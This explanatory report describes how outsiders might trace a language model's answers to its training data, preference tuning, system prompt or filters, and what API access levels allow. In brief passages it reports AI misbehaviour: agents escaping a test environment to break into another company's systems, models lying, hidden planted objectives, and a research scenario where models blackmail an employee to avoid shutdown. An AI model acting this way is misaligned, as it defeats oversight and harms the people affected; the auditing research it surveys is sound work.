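# Research APIs for tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, preference tuning and filters

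## How a deployed model's answer comes about and what can be traced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models. Nearly everyone who uses a leading model, including outside researchers, sees only the questions and the answers. When an answer is wrong or one-sided, they cannot tell from these alone where it came from. The model may have picked it up from the text it learned to predict, later training may have rewarded answers of that kind, or the company may have added an instruction or filter separately from training.

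A research API is one proposed remedy. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and AI companies already sell access to their models this way. A research API would let vetted researchers do more than ordinary customers can, such as search the training data or inspect the model's intermediate calculations, while the company keeps the model itself. What researchers could establish with these tools depends on how the model produces an answer.

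### From training text to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and has it predict each next token. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. To improve the predictions, the training software computes a gradient, which shows, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The software then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

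A model that has only been pretrained (a base model) continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with another about the capital of Germany, as Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The developer corrects this through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough to teach a model to follow instructions it had never seen.

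Preference tuning then makes the model favour answers that people or other models have judged better. In the classic method, annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, the developer trains a second model to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it learns from the comparisons without the second model. Both methods adjust the model's weights to reflect the annotators' preferences and the developer's rules. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so as a side effect models learn to agree with users.

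These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text and a final stretch on long documents. This took about 47 days for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights. The later stages, usually called post-training, took about nine days. They consisted of fine-tuning, preference tuning and a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

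Once the model is in use, its weights stay fixed. The company's software precedes each question with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often cannot see. The software may also add retrieved material, such as web pages or notes from earlier conversations. The model's layers turn all this into intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ with every input. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

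Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is about −1.02, the sum of the three logarithms. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer. Researchers can use log-probabilities to detect small changes in how likely the model is to give an answer, long before the wording of the answer changes.

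Finally, Timoneda describes classifiers that block certain requests before they reach the model, and filters that change an answer before it reaches the user. These deployment filters don't change the model's weights. A training-data filter removes documents before training begins, so its effects are built into the weights and can't be switched off afterwards.

### The answer as a formula

The whole process fits on one line:

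$$y \sim p(y \mid x, s;\ \theta(D, P)), \qquad \text{answer shown} = F(y)$$

Here $x$ is the user's input, and $s$ is the instructions and anything else the company's software adds to it. $D$ is the training data, including fine-tuning examples, and $P$ is the preference data. The weights $\theta$ are written $\theta(D, P)$ because training computes them from both. The sign $\sim$ means that the model's output $y$ is a random draw from the probabilities $p$, and $F$ is the deployment filter.

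*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tracing outputs, uses a similar expression, with the input, external context, model, training data and weights as the conditions. Separating $P$ from $D$ and adding $F$ is worthwhile because each can slant an answer separately. The formula is a simplification, since training also depends on the order of the data and on random starting values, and a filter can act on $x$, in which case there is no $y$.

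An ordinary API customer can change $x$ freely and write part of $s$. Everything else stays fixed and mostly hidden, and the customer sees only the combined result.

The hidden part of $s$ can affect the answer considerably. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built an open test environment because commercial products give researchers too little control over what an assistant remembers about its user. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in a total of 3,000 runs, with the same ten search results available every time a given question was asked. Adding one sentence saying that the user likes to read a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers per hundred. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. A researcher who saw only $x$ and the answer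 could not have known that the added sentence was there.

### A slanted answer and its possible sources

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant whether a city should cap rents, using twenty different wordings on different days. Almost every time, the answer sets out the case for caps at length and dismisses the objections in a sentence. This pattern is too consistent to be explained by chance in the sampling, but it has at least four other possible explanations.

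The slant may come from the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined six training datasets in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances of the documents and the models correlated at 0.88 on average, and the pattern was already present in most base models. This suggests a link, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the pretraining datasets also correlated with one another, at 0.96, so a model would probably correlate well even with a dataset it wasn't trained on.

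In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of an open model, Llama 2 13B, on news that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language prompts were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training text can therefore produce a slant, at least in a small model that had seen little Chinese before.

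Preference tuning may also shape a model's answer. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven open models before and after post-training by making them choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. They scored the choice in log-odds, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other, so zero means no preference. On China, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction their developer's nationality would suggest, although with so few models a simple count of directions is not statistically significant.

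Bladon and Bent's evidence points to post-training as a whole. They could not tell whether fine-tuning, preference tuning or safety training was responsible, because the developers disclose too little. They also could not rule out that the base models had leanings that the test failed to bring out.

Where a slant comes from seems to depend on the behaviour and on how one measures it, so these results do not establish a general rule. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases instead of politics, swapping instruction data between different pretrained models. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The rent question would need its own test.

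A line in the system prompt about how to handle housing policy could also have shaped the answer. Instructions and weights interact, so their effects are hard to separate from outside. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37. A mild slant in a product may therefore come from a strong slant in the weights that an instruction has reduced.

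Finally, a filter may be removing answers that lean the other way. Filters can badly mislead anyone who judges the model by the product's output. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that it answered. Anyone who counted the blocked requests as wrong answers would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

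With open weights, a researcher can easily check whether a behavior comes from the weights or from filters by running the model without the company's software. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Chinese models this way and found that the official web chatbots censored many prompts that the same models answered when run locally. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between weights and filters as "empirically opaque".

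A model's answer can also depend on the user's politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems and assigned the user's political identity at random. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted each user's position, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else. The researcher with the rent question should therefore check that none of the twenty wordings hints at the researcher's own politics.

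Several of these explanations can hold at once, and Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of AI writing help in the 2026 Swedish election, similarly warns against treating slanted output as direct evidence of a model's ideology.

### Four questions inside "why"

Someone who asks why the assistant favours rent caps may want to know which part of the input mattered. They can find out by changing or deleting a piece of the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this test to users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from other AI systems. It then uses the measured influence to correct the model's own statement of what it relied on, and trains the model on the corrected statement. An assistant's account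 of its reasons is therefore a poor substitute for such measurements and should be checked against them.

Which step of the generation decided the answer is a separate question. The model may have been able to take either side until it happened to write "Rent caps protect", after which the rest followed. Or the activations may already have determined the answer before the first token appeared.

A third inquiry looks for training text that resembles the answer, and a fourth for training text that caused it. People confuse these two more often than the others. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference using the example of a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Any reliable page with that figure corroborates the answer, even if the model never trained on it. A page contributed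 to the answer only if a model trained without it would have answered differently, say with "at least 3,000 kilometres".

The documents that most resemble an answer may not be the ones that influenced it. Thousands of pages state the moon's diameter, so removing any single one would probably not change the model's answer. A text that shaped how the model argues about policy might affect its answer about rent without ever mentioning rent. Even methods meant to find causes can miss this difference. *Concept Influence* reports that traditional methods often find training data that looks like the output instead of data that produces the behaviour.

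"Cause" in all of this means a comparison with a model that someone trained, tuned, instructed or filtered differently. For the rent question the comparisons would be these:

| Suspected source | Symbol | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | $D$ | The model, and one trained without the articles in favour of caps |
| Preference tuning | $P$ | Two copies of one base model, tuned on different judgments |
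| System prompt and added material | $s$ | The same weights and question under different instructions |
| Deployment filter | $F$ | The output before and after filtering |

The choice of comparison affects how much influence a training example appears to have. Removing one article measures a different effect from removing every article on the subject. Anthropic instead describes influence functions, which use gradients to estimate such effects, in terms of adding a copy of an example.

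The rows of the table also differ in the time and money a change takes. Whoever controls an instruction can change it in seconds. Changing $D$ requires retraining the model, which would cost about $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model at $2 per hour for each processor. The ideal experiment would alter a large model's training data and measure the effect on its answers. Waight and colleagues say they could not run it because of the expense and because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models.

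### What exists so far

No provider of a leading closed model is known to offer outsiders tools for all of these comparisons. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) treats public access to even one of them, tracing answers to training examples, as something laboratories might one day choose to provide or a government might require.

The parts do exist separately. Seekr, an AI company, has an API that returns the fine-tuning examples that most influenced a given answer. It covers only models that customers have fine-tuned on Seekr's platform, and it leaves out preference and reinforcement tuning, so it could not test one of the main suspected causes in the rent case. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* predicts which behaviours training on a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress and traces them to the responsible data, but it requires access to that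 dataset.

Fully open models come closest to the complete set. The developers of OLMo and Apertus released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses them to follow how the models changed from stage to stage. Bladon and Bent say that using such checkpoints is the obvious next step for their own question. Ai2 quotes Goodfire's researchers as saying that with OLMo they could "intervene on a component and measure the effect" without guessing which part of the pipeline was responsible.

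What an outsider can trace in a closed model depends largely on what the developer discloses, a point that *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) makes about training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can test whether poisoned fine-tuning data caused this. The firm that deployed the assistant can search its logs and retrieved documents but cannot inspect the model. A regulator who has only the harmful answers must infer the cause from the system's outward behaviour, so any conclusion deserves much less confidence.

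## Levels of access to a model

Many levels of access are possible between that of a regulator who sees only a system's answers and that of a provider who can test everything. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts them into kinds and proposes a research API to provide some of them. To find the least access that would still let outsiders do useful safety research, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from industry labs, 26 studied models the lab had built. Only one of the 18 university papers involved that kind of access.

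### Five kinds of permission

Bucknall and Trager's list covers sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying, and a group they call "meta", which concerns the material around the model.

Sampling means sending prompts to the model automatically and collecting its answers. Broader access also lets the researcher choose how the software draws each token, and returns probabilities or logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. An API may give the log-probability of each token the model wrote, of the few most likely alternatives at each step, or of any token the researcher names. If an assistant always favours rent caps, a researcher who can name the tokens can still measure how likely the opposite verdict was.

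Fine-tuning access lets a researcher train a copy of the model further and then question it. The simplest form trains the copy on example answers. More flexible forms let the researcher define what the training should penalise (a custom loss function) or use reinforcement learning. For example, a researcher could train a copy on essays against rent caps to see how easily its slant on the subject changes, but this adds new text and doesn't reveal what the original training text contributed.

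Inspecting lets a researcher see the model's internals: its weights, gradients, activations for a given input, and attention patterns, which show how much the processing of each token draws on the others. The provider can allow this without releasing the raw numbers. For example, a researcher could submit a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, and train it to predict whether an answer will favour caps. The provider's servers would return only the probe's predictions.

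Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets one part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and checks whether the answer changes. This can be informative even if the researcher never sees the original values. In path patching, the researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

The meta group includes documentation, checkpoints, training data and model families (sets of related models that differ in a known respect, such as size or fine-tuning). A provider could open the whole training dataset, release a few summary figures about it, or allow a limited number of queries to check whether it contains a particular passage.

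A lack of information about how models were trained has already hindered attempts to explain their behaviour. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to preference tuning, then learned after publication that the model had never had any. Another group left out a comparison between two of OpenAI's model families, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, because they could not tell whether the two shared a base model. One interviewee said that a worrying behaviour was hard to interpret without the training data, because it might come straight from the data or from the model's own generalisation.

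### What the original proposal asked for

Bucknall and Trager recommended that a research API add five things to ordinary sampling:

- information about the model, including which one the researcher is dealing with, its size, its fine-tuning and its pretraining datasets
- logits and a choice of sampling algorithms
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning on example answers at the least, with details of how the provider carries it out
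- families of related models

They left out inspecting and modifying a model's internals because the methods for doing so were immature in 2023 and the internals are sensitive. They wrote that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the weights approximately without much difficulty.

On these terms, a researcher could test whether preference tuning produced the slant on rent if the available model family included two versions of one base model with different preference tuning. The researcher could not trace the slant to particular documents, because the proposal covers information about the datasets but not a way to search them. Bucknall and Trager expected legal obstacles even to sharing this information. They also wanted providers to share it only with the most trusted researchers, who might then be unable to publish results that depended on it.

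### Black, grey and white boxes

Later work usually ranks access by level. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal signals, such as log-probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full use of the weights, activations and gradients, whether the researcher holds the model or runs code on it remotely.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels by combining this ladder with how much the company tells outside evaluators and how much time they have. Each level includes the permissions of the levels below it.

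| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, the written reasoning, safety classifiers on or off | Excluded topics and sources, potentially dangerous topics included, areas covered by fine-tuning | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
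| AL3 (white-box) | Adds all activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, the classifiers themselves | Adds a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

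In practice, access can fall well short of AL1. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

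Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, so their order is a poor guide to how useful each level is for finding out where an answer came from. For the rent question, AL1 already includes some of the most valuable permissions. Without needing gradients, a researcher at that level could read the system prompt, repeat the question with the safety classifiers switched off, and run it on earlier checkpoints to see when the slant appeared.

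The names of the levels are also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own examples as grey-box access, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count fine-tuning as white-box. Readers told that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore also need a list of what the auditor was permitted to do.

### Why the weights are not enough

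A more serious problem for attribution, the tracing of answers to training examples, is that black-, grey- and white-box access do not include the training data. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, outside-the-box access, along with code, documentation and other information about how a developer built and deployed a system. Their table of auditing techniques lists studying the data as possible only with outside-the-box access.

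Anyone can download Qwen 2.5 and have complete white-box access to it, but that was not enough for Bladon and Bent to tell which part of its post-training had moved it in China's favour. A researcher with the weights can calculate how a small change to any of them would affect the answer about rent. To estimate a particular article's influence, the researcher must also calculate how training on that article would have changed the weights, which requires having the article. The weights contain no list of the documents used to train them. Outsiders have extracted some training text from models, even through ordinary APIs, but a few recovered passages do not show what else was in the data.

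Data without the model is also insufficient, since finding every article in favour of rent caps would not show that any of them contributed to the answer. Charnock and colleagues similarly expect hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model to be very hard to detect from outputs alone, even for an evaluator with the full dataset. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access failed. The result favours deeper access, but it can't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

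Charnock and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating information about training data separately from access to the model. The fullest disclosure they describe includes "controlled querying of datasets", but their list for AL3, the highest access level, mentions only the breakdown of the datasets and how the developer prepared them. A researcher at that level might learn what share of the data was news but have no way to check whether it included a particular article about rent.

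### What OpenAI's customers get in late 2026

Commercial APIs give much less access than AL3, and for some features they have become more restrictive. Bucknall and Trager recorded what three companies offered on 10 August 2023. None let customers inspect or modify a model's internals, see its training data or use its checkpoints. The table compares some of their other findings with OpenAI's documentation from late 2026. The entries for Anthropic and Google date from 2023 and may not match those companies' current APIs.

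| Feature | August 2023 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | OpenAI: up to five likeliest tokens; Anthropic and Google: none | Only with reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow |
| Control over sampling | Basic settings at all three | Temperature and top_p only with reasoning off |
| Written reasoning | Not recorded | Encrypted; the response format has a field for a summary |
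| Fine-tuning | OpenAI: base GPT-3 models; Anthropic: by individual enquiry; Google: none | Closed to new users, ending for existing ones |
| Refusals | Not recorded | Labelled separately, with an explanation |
| Fixed versions | Not recorded | Dated versions, each available until its shutdown date |

The change to log-probabilities matters most for tracing answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only when "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, has no such setting, so its customers get less access than GPT-3's did in 2023. GPT-6.1 Terra does have it, but results based on log-probabilities measured with reasoning off may not hold for the answers Terra gives after reasoning.

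Customers can't read the full reasoning either. According to *Create a model response* in OpenAI's technical reference, the API can return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form. The customer's software sends them back so that the model can continue from them in the next turn. The response format also has a field for a summary of the reasoning. A summary could suggest what to test next, but the researcher can't compare it with the full text.

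The refusal label makes it easy to count refusals without guessing from the wording. It would have helped with the *EnigmaForge* problem of counting blocked requests as wrong answers, if every provider's filters had returned such a label. It does little to separate the model from its filters, because it comes with only an explanation and no classifier score.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that the company is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted by a customer in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that are already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Charnock and colleagues had cited OpenAI's earlier fine-tuning service as evidence that companies could provide AL2.

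Fixed versions of a model are available only for a limited time. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, less than seventeen months after the date in its name. Anyone who wants to repeat a study after that will need another way to access the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity.

### How much deeper access helps

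Casper and colleagues give the fullest argument that querying a system, known as black-box access, is not enough to audit it. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Auditors find only the faults their queries trigger, and a developer who knows the queries can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying faults. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a filter separately from the model behind it.

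Their example is a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model might search for cases and find none. It would be better evidence that the model will not treat conservative and liberal users differently if a classifier trained on its activations could not tell them apart. Access to activations helps most when the auditor wants to show that a behaviour is absent. Queries may be enough to show that a behaviour is present, as Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion did.

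Casper and colleagues survey existing research. Their survey establishes that deeper access makes more techniques possible, but it gives little indication of how much better auditors would do in a given case. Some of the research also suggests a way to test closed models without access to their weights. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model, with full access to its weights, and then tried on the closed models.

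Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit directly by varying three resources together: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. They call the queries "data", but this does not mean training data. For each combination, they trained a probe to do the auditor's job on cases with known answers, then tested it on new cases. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or log-probabilities, then the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Computing power meant the size of the probe.

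The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. For a classifier $f$ and a group label $a$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\bigr|$$

which is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is defined entirely by the classifier's outputs.

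In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but had similar confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Probes that saw only the predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

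The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie, after training on cases where the system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Probes with that one layer scored 0.92 with 100 example conversations and 0.98 with 3,000, while probes with no hidden layers scored only 0.90 even with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

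Scores varied widely between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access had much more room to improve the score on Mistral. The probes also did badly on kinds of lying they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. On these, the average with full access and the most examples fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lie, deeper access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training set.

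These results support Casper and colleagues on detecting manipulation, where no number of queries could replace access to the model's internals. They also suggest that auditors sometimes need much less than white-box access. For familiar kinds of lies, access to one hidden layer gave nearly all of the benefit, and a provider might share that layer more readily than the whole model. However, two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the trade-offs they found may not represent other audits. Their charts of those trade-offs also show the best of 64 runs on the test cases, so a typical run would do worse.

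None of the three tasks is attribution, so the results don't show how many queries would make up for a missing training dataset. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or weights, and they name both as future work. Their probes also learned from many cases with known answers. Such cases take a lot of computation to produce for attribution, because each may require retraining the model.

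## Following an answer as it is generated

A researcher can learn a lot about an answer before looking for its causes in the training data, for instance by finding the point up to which it could still have turned out differently. The least demanding way to look for that point requires only log-probabilities, and the most demanding requires the model's activations.

### Near misses in the log-probabilities

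Some APIs return log-probabilities with each answer, which show where another token was also likely and the model came close to writing something else. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answering a physics question. The model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. The answer reads as confident, but the model was less than twice as likely to write the token "9" as the token "8", with probabilities of 54% and 29% (log-probabilities of −0.62 and −1.24).

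Log-probabilities describe only the next token. Many close choices are between words that lead to the same conclusion, such as "rent caps" and "rent controls", and log-probabilities don't show which choices affected the conclusion. They are also misleading at the end of an answer, when the text already written leaves the model little choice. In another GPT-3.5 answer, the estimated confidence in the result was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

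OpenAI still provides log-probabilities for some current models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, when reasoning is off, but customers may not always get the alternative tokens. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several GPT-5 models received the log-probability of the token the model had written, but requests for two or more alternatives sometimes caused a server error. Without the alternatives, a researcher can see that the model nearly chose a different token, but not which one.

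### Resampling from a partial answer

To find out whether a close call mattered, the researcher can have the model finish the answer many times from the same point. Suppose a model must recommend either option A, a rent cap, or option B, no cap. The researcher cuts one of its answers just before a certain sentence and has the model write 100 endings, then does the same with the sentence included. If 70 of the first hundred recommend A and only 30 of the second, the sentence shifted the outcome by 40 percentage points. The standard error of that shift is

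$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}+\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{100}}\approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 53 points.

The 40 points may understate the sentence's effect, because the model can write the same sentence again in the first hundred endings. If 25 of them contained it, and 30% of those 25 recommended A, then about 83% of the other 75 recommended A, and the sentence's effect would be 53 points. Testing every sentence also risks finding effects that don't exist. If none of an answer's 144 sentences had any effect, about seven would still appear, by chance, to shift an evenly balanced outcome by 14 points or more.

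The slanted assistant from the earlier example would probably show a different pattern. It favours rent caps almost every time, so nearly all endings would favour them even when resampling starts before the model has written anything. No sentence in the answer could then have created the slant, and resampling would not reveal where it came from.

Bigelow and colleagues resampled at every token in GPT-3.5's answers. At each position, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model write 30 endings from it, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They weighted the results by how likely each path was. This took about a million tokens, or $2, per answer, so they used only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

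A statistical test for sudden changes in the likely outcome then detected at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions and 27% of answers to school mathematics problems. It did so in 7% of short stories and in no answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

Some of these forks are easy to understand. On one question, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the model named Mia Sara in its first step and gave her the wrong birth year. After that, nearly every ending gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other forks are strange, such as one in a mathematics problem where the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the most likely answer from $3,528 to $504.

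With only thirty endings per token, however, chance can strongly affect the results. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) collected 200 endings at each position for 100 exam questions, using two models with 8 billion weights each. With that many samples, most of the small jumps smoothed out and only a few sharp forks remained. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

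Bigelow and colleagues also found a method that needs fewer samples, which detects the forks and averages neighbouring positions between them. In one setting, 30 endings per position were then about as accurate as 100. But the averaging did not help at the largest forks, which a researcher would most want to measure. Sampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the forks. Both studies relied mostly on questions with short answers that are easy to sort. Studying an essay about rent would require a reliable way to decide which side each ending took.

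Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute when a model reasons at length, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with sentences instead in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences per solution. For each sentence, they compared 100 endings generated after it with endings in which the model had replaced it with something different in meaning.

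Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Continuations from that point were far more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses the effect of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

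This is early evidence about where decisions occur in written reasoning, since it comes from only ten problems, all mathematical. The method can also underrate a sentence that contributed to the answer the user received, because replacing that sentence changes little if the model would have reached the same conclusion another way.

### Which APIs can continue a partial answer

Resampling requires an API that accepts the start of an answer and continues from it, a feature called prefill or prefix completion. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says both models return an error if a customer tries this, as Claude Fable 5.1 already did. The guide recommends using instructions in the system prompt instead. Instructions can influence how an answer begins, but they can't hold the wording fixed, which resampling needs. A researcher could paste the partial answer into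 the question and ask Claude to continue, but this changes the model's input, which might by itself change the endings.

Other companies do let users supply the first words of an answer. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains how to do this with its models. In August 2026, Huawei Cloud updated its instructions for doing so on the models it hosts, with a DeepSeek model as the example. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so researchers with enough hardware could resample from them on their own machines, but the hosted services let researchers do this without that hardware.

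Even if the closed models allowed this, it would be expensive. For reasoning as long as the solutions in *Thought Anchors*, which averaged about 4,200 tokens, generating 100 endings from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so tracing a single answer would cost about $1,200. A research API could reduce the cost by letting researchers choose a few sentences to test.

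### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer. Outsiders can't read it through OpenAI's API, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* confirms that Claude's reasoning also reaches customers encrypted. Most of the evidence about this reasoning therefore comes from open models, whose reasoning researchers can read and resample.

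A reason given in the text may have had almost no effect on the model's decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied an invented scenario in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee. They took 20 blackmailing answers from each of four open models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer came back anywhere in the reasoning.

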